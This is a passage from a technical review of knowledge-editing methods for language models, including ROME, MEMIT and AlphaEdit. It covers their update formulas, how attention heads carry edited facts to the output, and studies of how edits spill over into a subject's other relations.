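| Japan (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Belgium (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (2, 0, 0) | (0.8, 1.2, 0) | (1.6, 0.4, 0) |
| Rare key (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |

France returns the new value with or without the covariance, and Japan is unaffected. Belgium's gate is 0.6 without the covariance, enough to change its answer to "German", but only 0.2 with it, so the answer stays "French". The covariance also changes the rare key's output, even though that key is at right angles to France's, because the update limits changes along common directions by allowing larger ones along uncommon directions.

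The formula also depends on the model producing the stored key again when someone asks the question. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied cases where a single ROME edit wrecked a model in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. ROME's released code mixed two versions of the key in the denominator, one averaged over random texts and one from the subject alone. In GPT-2 XL, the two versions differ greatly when the subject is a single word at the start of a prompt. The denominator then averaged 0.04 instead of 9.60, which made the update very large. In the worst case, perplexity (higher means worse text prediction) rose from 69 to about 26,000.

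Using the averaged key throughout prevented the collapse, but only 5% of those edits worked, because the test prompts produced keys unlike the stored one. When Yang and colleagues put random text before the test prompts, all of the edits worked.

### MEMIT spreads the change over several layers

ROME searches for the output of one MLP. MEMIT searches for a change δ to the whole residual stream at the subject's last token, after the last layer it will edit, L. The target is z = h^L + δ. It then edits the layers from the lowest upwards, and asks layer ℓ to supply the share

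$$r^{\ell} = \frac{z - h^{L}}{L - \ell + 1}$$

of the gap that still remains. In GPT-J, where MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8, layer 3 should close a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of the rest, and layer 8 whatever is left. If every layer succeeds, each contributes one sixth. MEMIT recomputes the keys and the gap after each layer, since an edit changes the inputs of the layers above it.

Within a layer, MEMIT puts the keys of all the new facts in the columns of K₁ and the missing parts of their values in the columns of R. The update is

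$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

where C₀ is the covariance of ordinary keys multiplied by a weight λ, typically 15,000. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) traces the difference from ROME to how each method treats the new pairs. ROME requires an exact fit, whereas MEMIT includes the new pairs in the same least-squares error as the old ones. For a single fact the formula reduces to

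$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C_0^{-1}k^*)^{\top}}{1 + k^{*\top}C_0^{-1}k^*}$$

This is ROME's update with an extra 1 in the denominator, so the layer falls short of its target. In the worked example, with C₀ equal to the identity, using one MEMIT layer for the full change would move France only halfway, to (1, 1, 0). A larger λ protects old keys better but writes less of the new value.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* suggests that the exact fit is why ROME handles paraphrases slightly better than MEMIT when there are few edits. But ROME's performance in GPT-J began to degrade at 32 edits, while MEMIT still made the new object more likely than the old one for 98.9% of facts after 10,000 edits.

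The planned equal shares don't have equal effects. *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025) replaced one layer's MLP output at a time with its intended new value and scored how much this contributed to the new object's probability. The scores varied by layer, and every layer except the strongest scored below 0.7.

Spreading the change across layers also gives some attention heads inputs they did not receive during the search for δ. The search adds δ only after layer L, so heads in the lower layers read the original subject vector. Once MEMIT has changed the weights, heads in layers 4 to 8 of GPT-J read a partly edited vector instead.

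### AlphaEdit restricts the change to unused directions

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replace MEMIT's compromise between old and new pairs with a projection. They collect a large set of keys to preserve, K₀, from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and find the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ whose eigenvalue is zero. These are directions that no preserved key uses. With those eigenvectors as the columns of Û, the matrix P = ÛÛᵀ removes everything else, so that PK₀ = 0 and

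$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

Any update of the form ΔP leaves the preserved outputs as they were. The edit then only has to fit the new values while staying small and leaving alone the keys of earlier edits, K_p. The solution is

$$\Delta_{AlphaEdit} = R K_1^{\top}P\,\big(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I\big)^{-1}$$

In the worked example, if the preserved keys are those of Japan and Belgium, the only unused direction is (0.8, 0, −0.6). Without the penalty on size, the gate becomes the first coordinate minus three quarters of the third, which is 1 for France and 0 for both Japan and Belgium. For the rare key it is −0.75, a larger disturbance than under ROME. If France's key lay entirely within the preserved directions, AlphaEdit could not write anything.

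That limit matters in practice because the sample has 100,000 keys, far more than the number of coordinates in each key, and eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. Fang and colleagues therefore treat eigenvalues up to 0.01 as zero. This makes the protection approximate, and it covers only keys like those in the sample. After 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, the score for facts about neighbouring subjects was 67.9%, better than MEMIT's 51.6% but well below the unedited model's 89.5%.

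Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same result, 69.0%. They found that performance held for up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000.

The projection does not separate facts about the same subject. Questions about France's language and France's capital produce nearly the same key, so a matrix that returns a new value for one will also return it for the other, even if its output for Japan is unchanged.

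### How strong the new value is

The edited value usually does more than put o\* in first place. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, compared the average probability of facts the models had learned in pretraining with that of facts they had edited in. They used EMMET, a version of ROME that can edit in batches, alongside MEMIT and AlphaEdit:

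| Model | Pretrained fact | EMMET | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

This happens because the search keeps raising the probability of o\* long after o\* has become the top answer. Gupta and colleagues tried stopping as soon as o\* ranked first for every prompt in the search. With EMMET in GPT-2 XL, the average probability of o\* dropped to 0.47. Early stopping also helped in long editing runs. After 10,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B with EMMET, the new object ranked above the old one for 93% of facts, up from 85% without early stopping.

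MEMIT limits the size of δ. The settings in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) cap its length at 0.75 times that of the original hidden state in GPT-J, and 0.9 times in LLaMA. Even a vector within that cap has side effects, because attention heads read the residual stream after normalisation. If δ is 0.75 times as long as the original vector and at right angles to it, their sum is 1.25 times as long as the original, so normalisation shrinks the original vector's contribution at "France" to 80% of its former size.

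The imbalance grows over many edits. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to LLaMA3-8B, the edited matrices had more than ten times their original norm, and the edited layers accounted for 85% of the summed output norms of all layers. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking" and argue that the edits succeed this way, by overriding the rest of the model. But when they added a penalty on norm growth to MEMIT, the share of successful edits rose from 50% to 86%, which counts against the stronger claim that edits need large norms to work.

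### Optimising through frozen layers

The search for the new value changes no weights, and only attention carries information from "France" to the final token, so the gradient that shapes the value must come back through the model's existing attention heads. A small calculation shows which heads matter most.

Take one head at the final token. Let A_s be its attention weight on the subject, a_s the raw score from which the softmax computes that weight, V_s the subject's value vector, and V̄ the head's weighted average over all positions. With the final token's query held fixed, a small change to the subject vector alters the weighted sum by

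$$d\Big(\sum_j A_jV_j\Big) = A_s\,\big[\,dV_s + (V_s - \bar V)\,da_s\,\big]$$

The dV_s term is the change in the value path, and the term with da_s is the change in the attention pattern. Both terms are proportional to A_s, the head's attention to the subject. Other things being equal, a head that gives "France" 40% of its attention responds forty times as strongly as one that gives it 1%. Gradient descent therefore starts by acting through heads that already attend to the subject, such as mover heads.

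Some of those heads also turn country vectors into languages. If a head extracts "German" from Austria's vector, an edit can reduce the loss efficiently by moving France's vector towards Austria's in the directions that head reads. This is the main reason to expect an edit to reuse the recall circuit.

The calculation holds only for small changes, but the search can move the vector a long way. As it moves, heads that began with little attention on the subject may come to attend to it strongly. The loss has no term for attention patterns, and its only prompt about the subject's other properties is "France is a". A vector achieves a low loss if it leaves attention unchanged and replaces "French" with "German" in what the mover head reads, which would use the circuit normally. A vector also achieves a low loss if it pulls attention away from the words "official language" and pushes "German"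 through every head that reads "France", which would use the same heads in a way that no longer depends on the question.

Models seem to use the edit abnormally. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) measured a signal at ROME's edited layer in GPT-2 XL that was about 35 times its usual size. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that attention to the edited subject shifts even though the attention heads' weights stay the same.

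Other observations look more like ordinary recall. Yao, Fang and colleagues changed a model's answer for Japan's official language to Korean and tracked the answer's rank at the final token across layers. After a MEMIT edit, the answer rose gradually through the middle and late layers, as in the unedited model but somewhat earlier. With WISE, a method that modifies a late MLP, it jumped at layer 29. The test covers only one fact, and a gradual rise doesn't show which attention heads produced it.

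After Meng and colleagues used ROME to change Liberty Island's location to Scotland in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond. A vector that only raised the score of "Scotland" would not produce that answer. The later layers may have used the new location to recall a Scottish lake, but a vector that favoured Scottish names in general could have had the same effect.

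## How attention heads carry the new object to the final token

An edit to an MLP puts a new vector at the subject's position, and only attention heads can move that information to the final token, where the model makes its prediction. The evidence about which heads do this comes mostly from one fact in GPT-2 medium and from averages over whole attention layers in larger models.

### From "controller" to "Intel"

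Yao and colleagues edited GPT-2 medium so that it would complete "Platform Controller Hub was created by" with "Intel". Before the edit, the model gave "Intel" a probability close to zero. The mover head L15H3 attended to "Controller" in the subject, and its output favoured "controller", so it was copying part of the prompt.

After a ROME edit, the same head's output favoured "Intel". Support for the new object built up over several layers, and by layer 15 "Intel" was the top token at the end of the prompt. Yao and colleagues conclude that the head had switched from copying a word to extracting the edited information from the subject.

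This shows that an existing head can carry a new object without any change to its own weights, but not that a head which carried the old object o now carries o\*. Intel does make the Platform Controller Hub, so the edit supplied a true fact that the model had failed to recall, and the model had no working circuit for it that the edit could reuse.

The case also leaves open what changed in the head, because its output looks the same under three explanations. ROME writes at the subject's last token, "Hub", and information there cannot flow back to the earlier word "Controller". The head may have moved its attention from "Controller" to "Hub". It may also have given "Hub" some attention all along, and the new value there could have outweighed the old output. Or the edit may have altered the vector at "Controller" too, since ROME's weight change affects every token whose key overlaps with the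 stored one.

For comparison, Yao and colleagues installed the same fact with FT-M, a form of fine-tuning that trains one MLP and computes the loss only on the answer. When they trained the MLP in layer 0, its output gave "Intel" a logit above 10, and "Intel" immediately ranked first. The logit lens is unreliable this early in a model, but a logit that large is hard to dismiss.

Fine-tuning can bypass the mover heads because an MLP runs at every position, including the last one, and nothing in the training forces the change to take effect at the subject. The MLP can learn to produce "Intel" at the final word, "by", without a mover head carrying it there.

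Yao and colleagues also tried both methods at layers 6, 12 and 18. With FT-M, the rank of the new object jumped at the edited layer. With ROME, the new object's probability peaked a few layers later. Any edit that has to pass through attention should produce such a delay, so the delay is weak evidence about which heads are involved.

The edit at layer 18 is more informative because L15H3 comes before that layer and can't read anything written there, so other heads must have carried the new object. Which heads an edited fact uses therefore depends partly on the layer of the edit, and a late enough edit can't use the earlier mover heads.

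Both edited models also tended to answer "Intel" when Yao and colleagues asked an unrelated question, who created Windows Server. This is easy to explain for FT-M, because the edited prompt also ends in "created by". It is more surprising for ROME, whose change should depend on the subject. One possible reason is that the keys for "server" and "Hub" overlap, as Belgium's and France's did in the worked example. An edit that goes through a mover head can therefore still spread to other subjects.

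Yao and colleagues compared the circuits for direct and chained questions in unedited models. On average, 83% of the nodes and 63% of the edges in the circuit for the first step of a chained question reappeared in the circuit for the whole question. They give no figure for how much the edited circuit overlaps with the original one.

### Support for the new object over many edits

Cao and colleagues studied many more facts, in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. They compared four ways of installing a fact: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of a single MLP, and in-context editing, which states the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights. For each method they analysed about 50 successful edits and 50 failed ones. They used only facts that the unedited model got right, so unlike in the Intel case, the model already had a way of recalling the original object.

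They scored each layer's attention and MLP by how much its output raises the log-probability of a token y at the end of the prompt:

$$C_{\ell,c}(y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid h + u)}{p(y \mid h)}$$

Here h is the residual stream just before the component adds its output u, and p is the probability we get by applying the model's output matrix directly to a vector. An edit's effect is the change in this score.

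In successful edits, attention in the middle and late layers supplied most of the added support for o\*. MLPs contributed very little in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in LLaMA2-7B. (Attention and MLPs also both reduced support for the original object, as discussed later.)

Cao and colleagues measured only at the final token, which partly explains this result. Their scores leave out what the edited MLP writes at the subject. An object that ROME writes there has to reach the final token through attention, so attention was likely to score highly.

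The MLPs' low scores are more informative, because the France example didn't show whether mover heads extract the answer themselves or a later MLP converts the subject into it. If MLPs usually did the converting, they should provide much of the support for o\*. In GPT-2 XL they don't, which suggests that the heads' output already contains the new object in a form the output matrix can decode.

However, the scoring method may understate what MLPs do, because a token's log-probability can't rise much once the token is likely. A component that adds 3 to the logit of "German" scores 2.98 if the token's probability was 0.1% beforehand, but only 0.10 if it was 90%. The method therefore gives most of the credit to components that act first, and within each layer of these models attention acts before the MLP.

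Holmov and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring contributions to the logit itself, which doesn't level off in the same way. Across 1,000 edits, they compared how GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2 3B processed the original facts before editing and the new ones afterwards. Attention contributed much more to the new object than it had to the old one. With ROME, the increase began soon after the edited layer in GPT-2 XL but much later in LLaMA, in layers 19 to 21. MEMIT produced similar late peaks, in layers 25 to 35 of GPT-2 XL and 17 to 22 of LLaMA.

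MLPs after the edited layer made broadly similar contributions for old and new facts, except for a rise in layers 20 to 22 of LLaMA, right after the attention peak. That fits the modest MLP support that Cao and colleagues found in LLaMA2-7B.

Holmov and colleagues call the increase in attention's contribution "overattention" and argue that edits succeed because of it. The name is misleading, since they measured how much attention layers add to a logit, not how strongly heads attend to the subject. A head could attend to the subject exactly as before and still produce the same increase if the value it reads there favoured o\* more strongly.

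The answers being compared also differ greatly in probability. In GPT-2 XL, the original facts had an average probability of 0.045 and the ROME-edited facts 0.87, so one would expect larger contributions after the edit whichever heads were responsible. In LLaMA, the edited objects nearly always outranked the originals but had an average probability of only about 0.0002, so the LLaMA results measure contributions to tokens that the model would rarely produce.

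### What in-context editing shows about the layer averages

The in-context edits are a useful check on what Cao and colleagues' averages can show. For each edit, they placed 16 worked examples and then a sentence stating the new fact before the question. This changed no weights, but the attribution pattern was similar to that of the other methods, with middle and late attention layers providing most of the support for o\*.

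After a ROME edit, the new object o\* is present only in the altered vector at the subject. In an in-context edit, the object's name is in the prompt, and a head can copy it from there. Both edits produce much the same layer averages, so the averages don't show whether a mover head is extracting o\* from the subject or another head is copying a word from the prompt.

Yao and colleagues have evidence that in-context learning involves other heads. When they added a worked example to a prompt, the new circuit included attention heads that were not in the original one, and these heads attended mainly to the example. On a task about comparative adjectives, removing such heads cut the model's score from 62 to 33, while removing random heads cut it only to 58. In-context edits may well use similar heads, in roughly the same layers as the mover heads.

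Fine-tuning makes the averages look even less specific. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the layer 0 MLP in GPT-2 XL and report a pattern similar to ROME's, even though FT-M had written "Intel" directly at that layer in the smaller model. Either that direct route was unusual, or the averages hide it.

The four methods also differ greatly in how well their edits work. These are Cao and colleagues' results for GPT-2 XL on 120 CounterFact edits:

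| Method | What it changes | New fact recalled | Recalled when reworded | Unrelated facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | MLP in layer 0 | 97% | 9% | 80% |
| ROME | MLP in layer 17 | 100% | 80% | 86% |
| MEMIT | MLPs in layers 13 to 17 | 81% | 45% | 99% |
| In-context editing | Only the prompt | 99% | 70% | 17% |

When the question was reworded, the model mostly still recalled facts edited with ROME but lost most of the fine-tuned ones. In-context editing disrupted far more unrelated facts than any other method. If all four methods share the same broad attention pattern, we can't use that pattern to predict which uses of a new fact will succeed.

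The failed edits aren't much help as a comparison either. ROME succeeded on all 120 of these edits, so its roughly 50 failures must have come from other facts, which may differ from the successfully edited ones in ways unrelated to how the edit works.

The similarity is evidence against one version of the bypass hypothesis, in which an edited fact reaches the output mainly through MLPs at the final token. Attention in the middle and late layers seems to carry objects to the final position almost regardless of how they got into the model or the prompt. An edited fact thus uses the same stage of recall as an ordinary one, though the heads involved may differ.

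### Changed attention or changed values

A mover head can deliver more of the new object if the subject's value changes or if the head attends to the subject more. Suppose a head gives "France" 20% of its attention, and the edited vector there would add 10 to the logit of "German" if the head attended to nothing else. At 20%, the head adds 2. If the edit also raises the head's attention to "France" to 50%, the head adds 5, with 2 from the new value and 3 from the increased attention. The other positions then share 50% of the attention instead of 80%, so if they all lose in proportion, attention to the relation words falls by more than a third.

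*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) demonstrates this dilution with edits to attention. The edits were meant to make a model produce token B after token A by changing what a head reads and writes. Changing only the value had a weak effect because the head averages over all the positions it attends to. The difference between cases with and without A was about a third as large as with a similar edit to an MLP unit. The edit worked when it also changed the query and key weights, which control where the head attends.

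ROME and MEMIT can't change those weights, but they can alter the subject's vector so that the existing weights give it more attention. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* tested whether this happens when ROME edits GPT-J, using prompts that mention the edited subject but should not produce o\*. Some asked about another property of the subject, such as the colour of the Eiffel Tower after an edit to its location. Others stated the new fact and then asked about a different subject, such as the Louvre.

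The researchers compared how the final token distributed its attention before and after the edit, and called the difference attention drift. The model tended to give o\* a higher probability on prompts with more drift, with correlations of 0.62 for questions about other properties and 0.49 for questions about other subjects. The researchers also found the largest change in any single head's attention to the edited subject in each layer and summed these changes over layers. This sum had correlations of 0.53 and 0.55, respectively, with the probability of o\*, compared with 0.50 and 0.43 for the summed change over all heads.

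The paper concludes that excessive attention in a few heads is the main trigger, but the difference between 0.53 and 0.50 is too small to show this for questions about other properties. Correlation also doesn't rule out that a stronger edit independently causes both more drift and a higher probability for o\*.

Two patching experiments provide causal evidence. In the first, the researchers copied attention outputs from the edited model into the unedited one, on prompts that state the new fact and then ask about another subject. Replacing the outputs of six consecutive layers lowered the correct answer's probability by up to 3.74 percentage points, compared with 5.26 points for the full edit. On these prompts, attention outputs at the last token in the middle and upper layers therefore carried much of the edit's effect.

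In the second experiment, the researchers separated the effect of attention patterns from the effect of values by running the edited model with the original model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers. The heads read the edited vectors with their old attention patterns. In the example above, this would bring the head's contribution back from 5 to 2. The probability of o\* fell by 54% on one type of prompt and by 90% on the other, so most of the unwanted answers depended on changed attention patterns.

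These results apply to prompts where o\* is the wrong answer. On the prompt the edit was meant to change, new values seem to be enough in most cases. When editing included a penalty on heads that attended too strongly to the subject, the new object still outranked the old one for 99.8% of facts in GPT-J, compared with 99.9% without the penalty. The penalty doesn't remove all drift, and outranking the old object is a fairly easy test, but large shifts in attention evidently aren't needed to install a fact.

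This points to a mixture within the same heads, with the changed values fitting reuse and the changed attention patterns fitting a bypass.

### Comparing whole graphs before and after an edit

The most direct test of reuse would be to trace the circuit for each of many facts before and after an edit, then compare individual heads and edges. No study of recent models appears to have done this. For example, Zhao and colleagues trace circuits in unedited models to decide which weights to train. Cao and colleagues' scores combine all 25 heads in each attention layer of GPT-2 XL.

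The closest study is *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026), which used MEMIT to edit Gemma-2-2B one fact at a time and compared graphs for 500 CounterFact edits. The nodes of these graphs are features from a cross-layer transcoder, rather than heads or MLPs. The transcoder is a separate network trained to reproduce the model's MLP outputs from a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Many features respond to a recognisable topic.

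After MEMIT changed the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome in the model, new features appeared at the subject's last token in layers 7 to 10, which are among the layers MEMIT edited, and at the final token in late layers. One of the new features at the subject promotes the word "Italy". The features that disappeared were mostly at the final token in layers 15 to 25 and at the relation words "in the".

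An edit that changed the Pentium II's developer from Intel to Microsoft had a similar effect. A feature active in text about Hyper-Threading in processors disappeared, and one active in documentation for Transact-SQL, a Microsoft database language, appeared. The edit thus introduced content associated with Microsoft as well as the company's name.

Both cases are consistent with attention moving the new object from the subject to the position where the old answer used to form. But the graphs don't show which heads connect the two positions, so the new object could have taken a different path between them.

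Counting the changed nodes doesn't settle how much the circuit changed. Over the 500 edits, 94% of the nodes in the edited graphs were new, which limits the Jaccard coefficient to about 0.06 and makes the circuit look almost entirely different. Yet only 27% of the nodes in the original graphs had disappeared. Friedman and Song then kept only the changes that were larger than nearly all of those on prompts about other subjects. This left 14% of nodes as new and 3% as lost, so most of the apparent change was no larger than background variation.

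The transcoder also adds uncertainty, because it was built for the unedited model and fits an edited one less well. A score for how much of the graph runs through features rather than error terms fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact and barely changed on other prompts. Friedman and Song tried fine-tuning the transcoder on the edited model's activations, but this didn't restore the score, so they used the original version throughout. Some features also appeared in many unrelated edits, one in 12 out of 25. Friedman and Song suspect that these features reflect editing itself rather than the particular fact, which fits with Holmov and colleagues' finding, discussed later, that a single mask can undo many different edits.

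For 24 edits, Friedman and Song tested whether the new features matter by switching on the top-ranked 5% of them in the unedited model. The new object's logit rose by about 10, compared with about 6 when they chose the same number of features by overall influence. The model's original later layers can therefore turn these features into the new answer. But many of the features are already close to the output, and the experiment could amplify them to as much as eight times their normal strength. Scoring nodes only by how their outgoing connections had changed was no better than random selection at finding features that affected the answer.

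After an edit, some heads may keep carrying o instead of switching to o\*. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) examined a newer model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, after ROME and MEMIT edits, in cases where the model reverted to its original answer when the prompt changed. Certain heads in later layers still brought information about the original fact to the final token, and ablating them partly prevented the model from reverting.

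Together, these studies make it very likely that new objects written at the subject reach the output through middle and late attention, as in ordinary recall. It is much less certain that they pass through the same heads. The evidence for that comes mainly from L15H3, a head that was copying "controller" before the edit and had no correct answer to carry. A stronger test would start from facts the model already knows, such as France's official language, and swap each mover head's output between the edited and unedited models. If the head that supplied "French" before the edit provides most of the support for "German" after it, the edit has reused that head.

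## Whether the relation still selects the answer

An edited MLP writes nearly the same output at "France" regardless of the question, so only the relation words can keep the model from answering "German" when asked for the capital. How well they do this depends on how the model combines information from the subject and the relation.

### Recall as a sum of contributions

Chughtai and colleagues argue that the model mostly adds together information from the subject and the relation. In their account, several components independently raise the correct answer's logit in different ways, and their combined contributions make it the highest. They tested this mainly in Pythia-2.8b, with 106 hand-written prompts covering ten relations.

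Excluding several components that lowered the correct answer's logit, mover heads supplied 18% of that logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and the MLPs at the final token 30%. Like relation heads, these MLPs raise the logits of many answers of the kind the question asks for.

The runners-up reflect both kinds of support. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the model ranked "France" first, followed by "Belgium", a country with no connection to the tower, and "Paris", which is connected to the tower but isn't a country.

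Chughtai and colleagues also cut each group's direct connection to the output and measured how much the model's loss, its error on the correct answer, increased:

| Question | Mover heads cut | Relation heads cut | Mixed heads cut | MLPs cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark's country | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| Country's capital | 67% | 206% | 91% | 223% |
| Athlete's sport | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
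| Food's main nutrient | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

If recall works this way, the relation can favour the right kind of answer but can't block an attribute of the wrong kind. The relation has more control in the three-stage account, where attention heads extract only the requested attribute. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads that behave more like that, all for facts about countries. One of them attended more to the subject when the prompt asked for a country or a city.

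### When the new object outweighs the relation

To see what this means for an edit, suppose the mover heads that read "France" add 3 to the scores of both "French" and "Paris", whatever the question. Relation heads and MLPs add 4 to every language if the prompt asks for a language, and 4 to every city if it asks for a capital. The right answer then scores 7 on either question.

An edit now adds an amount e to "German" at the subject and changes nothing else. With "French", "German", "Paris" and "Berlin" as the only candidates, the results are:

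| e | Language question: "German" against "French" | Probability of "German" | Capital question: "German" against "Paris" | Probability of "German" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 against 7 | 5% | 0 against 7 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 8 against 7 | 73% | 4 against 7 | 4% |
| 6 | 10 against 7 | 95% | 6 against 7 | 26% |
| 8 | 12 against 7 | 99% | 8 against 7 | 72% |

Any e between 3 and 7 changes the answer about the language to "German" and leaves "Paris" as the capital. Above 7, "German" becomes the answer to both questions. ROME's search often continues until o\* has a probability of 95% or more, and in this example going from 95% to 99% is enough to make the answer about the capital wrong.

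The edit may also draw attention away from the relation words. Suppose this halves the relation's contribution, from 4 to 2, with e at 6. On the language question, "German" and "French" both lose 2, so "German" stays at about 95%. On the capital question, "Paris" falls to 5 and "German" scores highest, at 6. Testing only the edited fact would therefore not reveal the relation's loss of influence.

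### How often the new object intrudes

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduces *RippleEdits*, a benchmark that includes a test called relation specificity. The test checks whether an edit to one relation leaves the subject's other relations unchanged, except those that depend on the edited one. For example, after an edit to the musician Prince's sibling, the model should still give the same answer about Prince's mother. The dependent relations come from a list made by hand for each relation. Changing someone's mother, for instance, should also change their aunts and uncles.

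Cao and colleagues ran this test on 120 edits from the benchmark's Popular subset, which covers well-known entities:

| Method | GPT-2 XL: edit success | GPT-2 XL: relation specificity | LLaMA2-7B: edit success | LLaMA2-7B: relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| ROME | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| MEMIT | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| In-context editing | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

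Cao and colleagues give no relation specificity score for the unedited model, so ROME's 0.27 may not mean a loss of nearly three quarters. A score of about 0.7 is a fairer reference point than 1, because two versions of a method that adjusts activations while the model runs scored 0.66 and 0.71 in GPT-2 XL despite changing almost nothing, with edit success of 5% and 2%. MEMIT's advantage over ROME in GPT-2 XL is also doubtful, because nearly half of MEMIT's edits failed and a failed edit has less effect to spread to other relations.

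The in-context result for LLaMA2-7B suggests that the model can use a new fact and still keep it separate from the subject's other facts, although the worked examples in the prompt may have helped. Much of ROME's damage to this model therefore probably comes from how it writes the fact into the weights.

Three other studies compared probabilities instead. They asked about another relation of the edited subject and checked whether the right answer was still more likely than o\*. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, and Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, used older models. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, repeated Zhang and colleagues' test on newer ones. The table gives the share of questions on which the right answer stayed ahead:

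| Study | Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 100% | 41% | not tested |
| | GPT-J | 100% | 49% | not tested |
| | LLaMA2-7B | 100% | 54% | not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 86% | 22% | 26% |
| | GPT-J | 80% | 7% | 18% |
| Ye and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 43% | 27% |
| | Mistral-7B | 98% | 49% | 30% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 94% | 33% | 25% |

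The two results for ROME in GPT-J, 49% and 7%, differ mainly because the tests used different questions. Liu and colleagues built theirs from the unedited model's top predictions, so the unedited scores are 100%. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-J gave the right answer an average probability of only 7% before the edit. A large addition to o\* should outweigh a weakly supported fact more easily than a strongly supported one, as in the invented example.

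Zhang and colleagues also found that the subject matters far more than the relation in triggering these errors. After a ROME edit in GPT-J, the average probability of o\* rose from 0.6% to 54% on questions about the same subject and a different relation. On questions about a different subject and the same relation, it rose from 0.3% to only 2.5%. (They call the first test "subject specificity" and the second "relation specificity", the reverse of the usage in *RippleEdits*.)

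Comparing the right answer with o\* can miss another kind of error. After Liu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to give Chinese as Lionel Messi's native language, the model gave Shanghai Shenhua as his club instead of FC Barcelona. If "Barcelona" remained more likely than "Chinese", the comparison would count this as a success. The wrong answer is still a football club, so the relation had selected the right kind of answer from a subject vector that now carried information about China. This looks more like the normal recall circuit working on altered information than a bypass.

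The size of the edit also seems to matter. Ye and colleagues traced oversized subject vectors to a high learning rate, 0.5, which was carried over from ROME and MEMIT into many other editing methods. Lowering it to 0.01 in MEMIT returned the vectors to a normal size in Llama-3.1-8B. It also reduced intrusions of o\* more than a version of MEMIT designed to prevent them. This supports the idea that edits often override the relation, though a lower learning rate may change the vector's direction as well as its length.

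### Several edits to one subject

If the relation still selects the answer, a model should be able to hold a new language and a new capital for France at once. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, tested such combinations with a benchmark of 22,064 facts about 4,503 subjects, an average of 4.9 facts per subject, compared with 1.1 in CounterFact.

In a pilot with MEMIT and GPT-J, each subject received one, two or three edits while the total number of edits stayed fixed. Success on the edited prompts and their paraphrases fell as the number of edits per subject rose, but facts about neighbouring subjects were unaffected. A follow-up experiment compared edits to one subject with edits to different subjects, using six methods in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA2-7B and repeating each test 30 times. ROME, MEMIT and a related method called PMET did much worse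 when the edits shared a subject. Results for the other three methods changed little, but those methods were less effective to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall.

Later edits damaged earlier ones. The first edit in a sequence scored much lower when the last edit concerned the same subject than when it concerned a different one. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the keys, which had a cosine similarity close to 1 for two facts about the same subject.

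The formulas show why this causes trouble. Suppose one MEMIT layer receives two facts with the same key k and the missing values r₁ and r₂. Writing a for kᵀC₀⁻¹k, the update changes the layer's output for that key by

$$\Delta k = \frac{a}{1+2a}\,(r_1 + r_2)$$

The fraction is always less than one half, so each fact gets less than half of its intended change. If the edits in the invented example were meant to add 6 to "German" and 6 to "Lyon", each would add less than 3, and "French" and "Paris" would stay ahead. With sequential ROME edits, the second value replaces the first, and the search for the second value does not preserve the earlier fact.

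A variant called MEMIT-Merge avoids the conflict by searching for one value that satisfies all the new facts about a subject. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports that models edited this way recall the new facts when the prompt uses the same wording as the edit. Since these facts share one subject vector, the model has to use the relation words to choose between them. This is perhaps the best evidence that a relation can still select among edited facts.

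The shared value is fragile, however. In 200 samples with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers added random noise to the value and measured how much they could add before accuracy fell below a threshold such as 90%. The average limit was 92.9 for a single edited fact and 23.3 for several facts about one subject. They attribute the difference to the gradients for different relations being nearly at right angles. But such gradients barely oppose each other, and unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly at right angles anyway. A simpler explanation is that each new object now has to score higher than the other new objects as well as the original answer.

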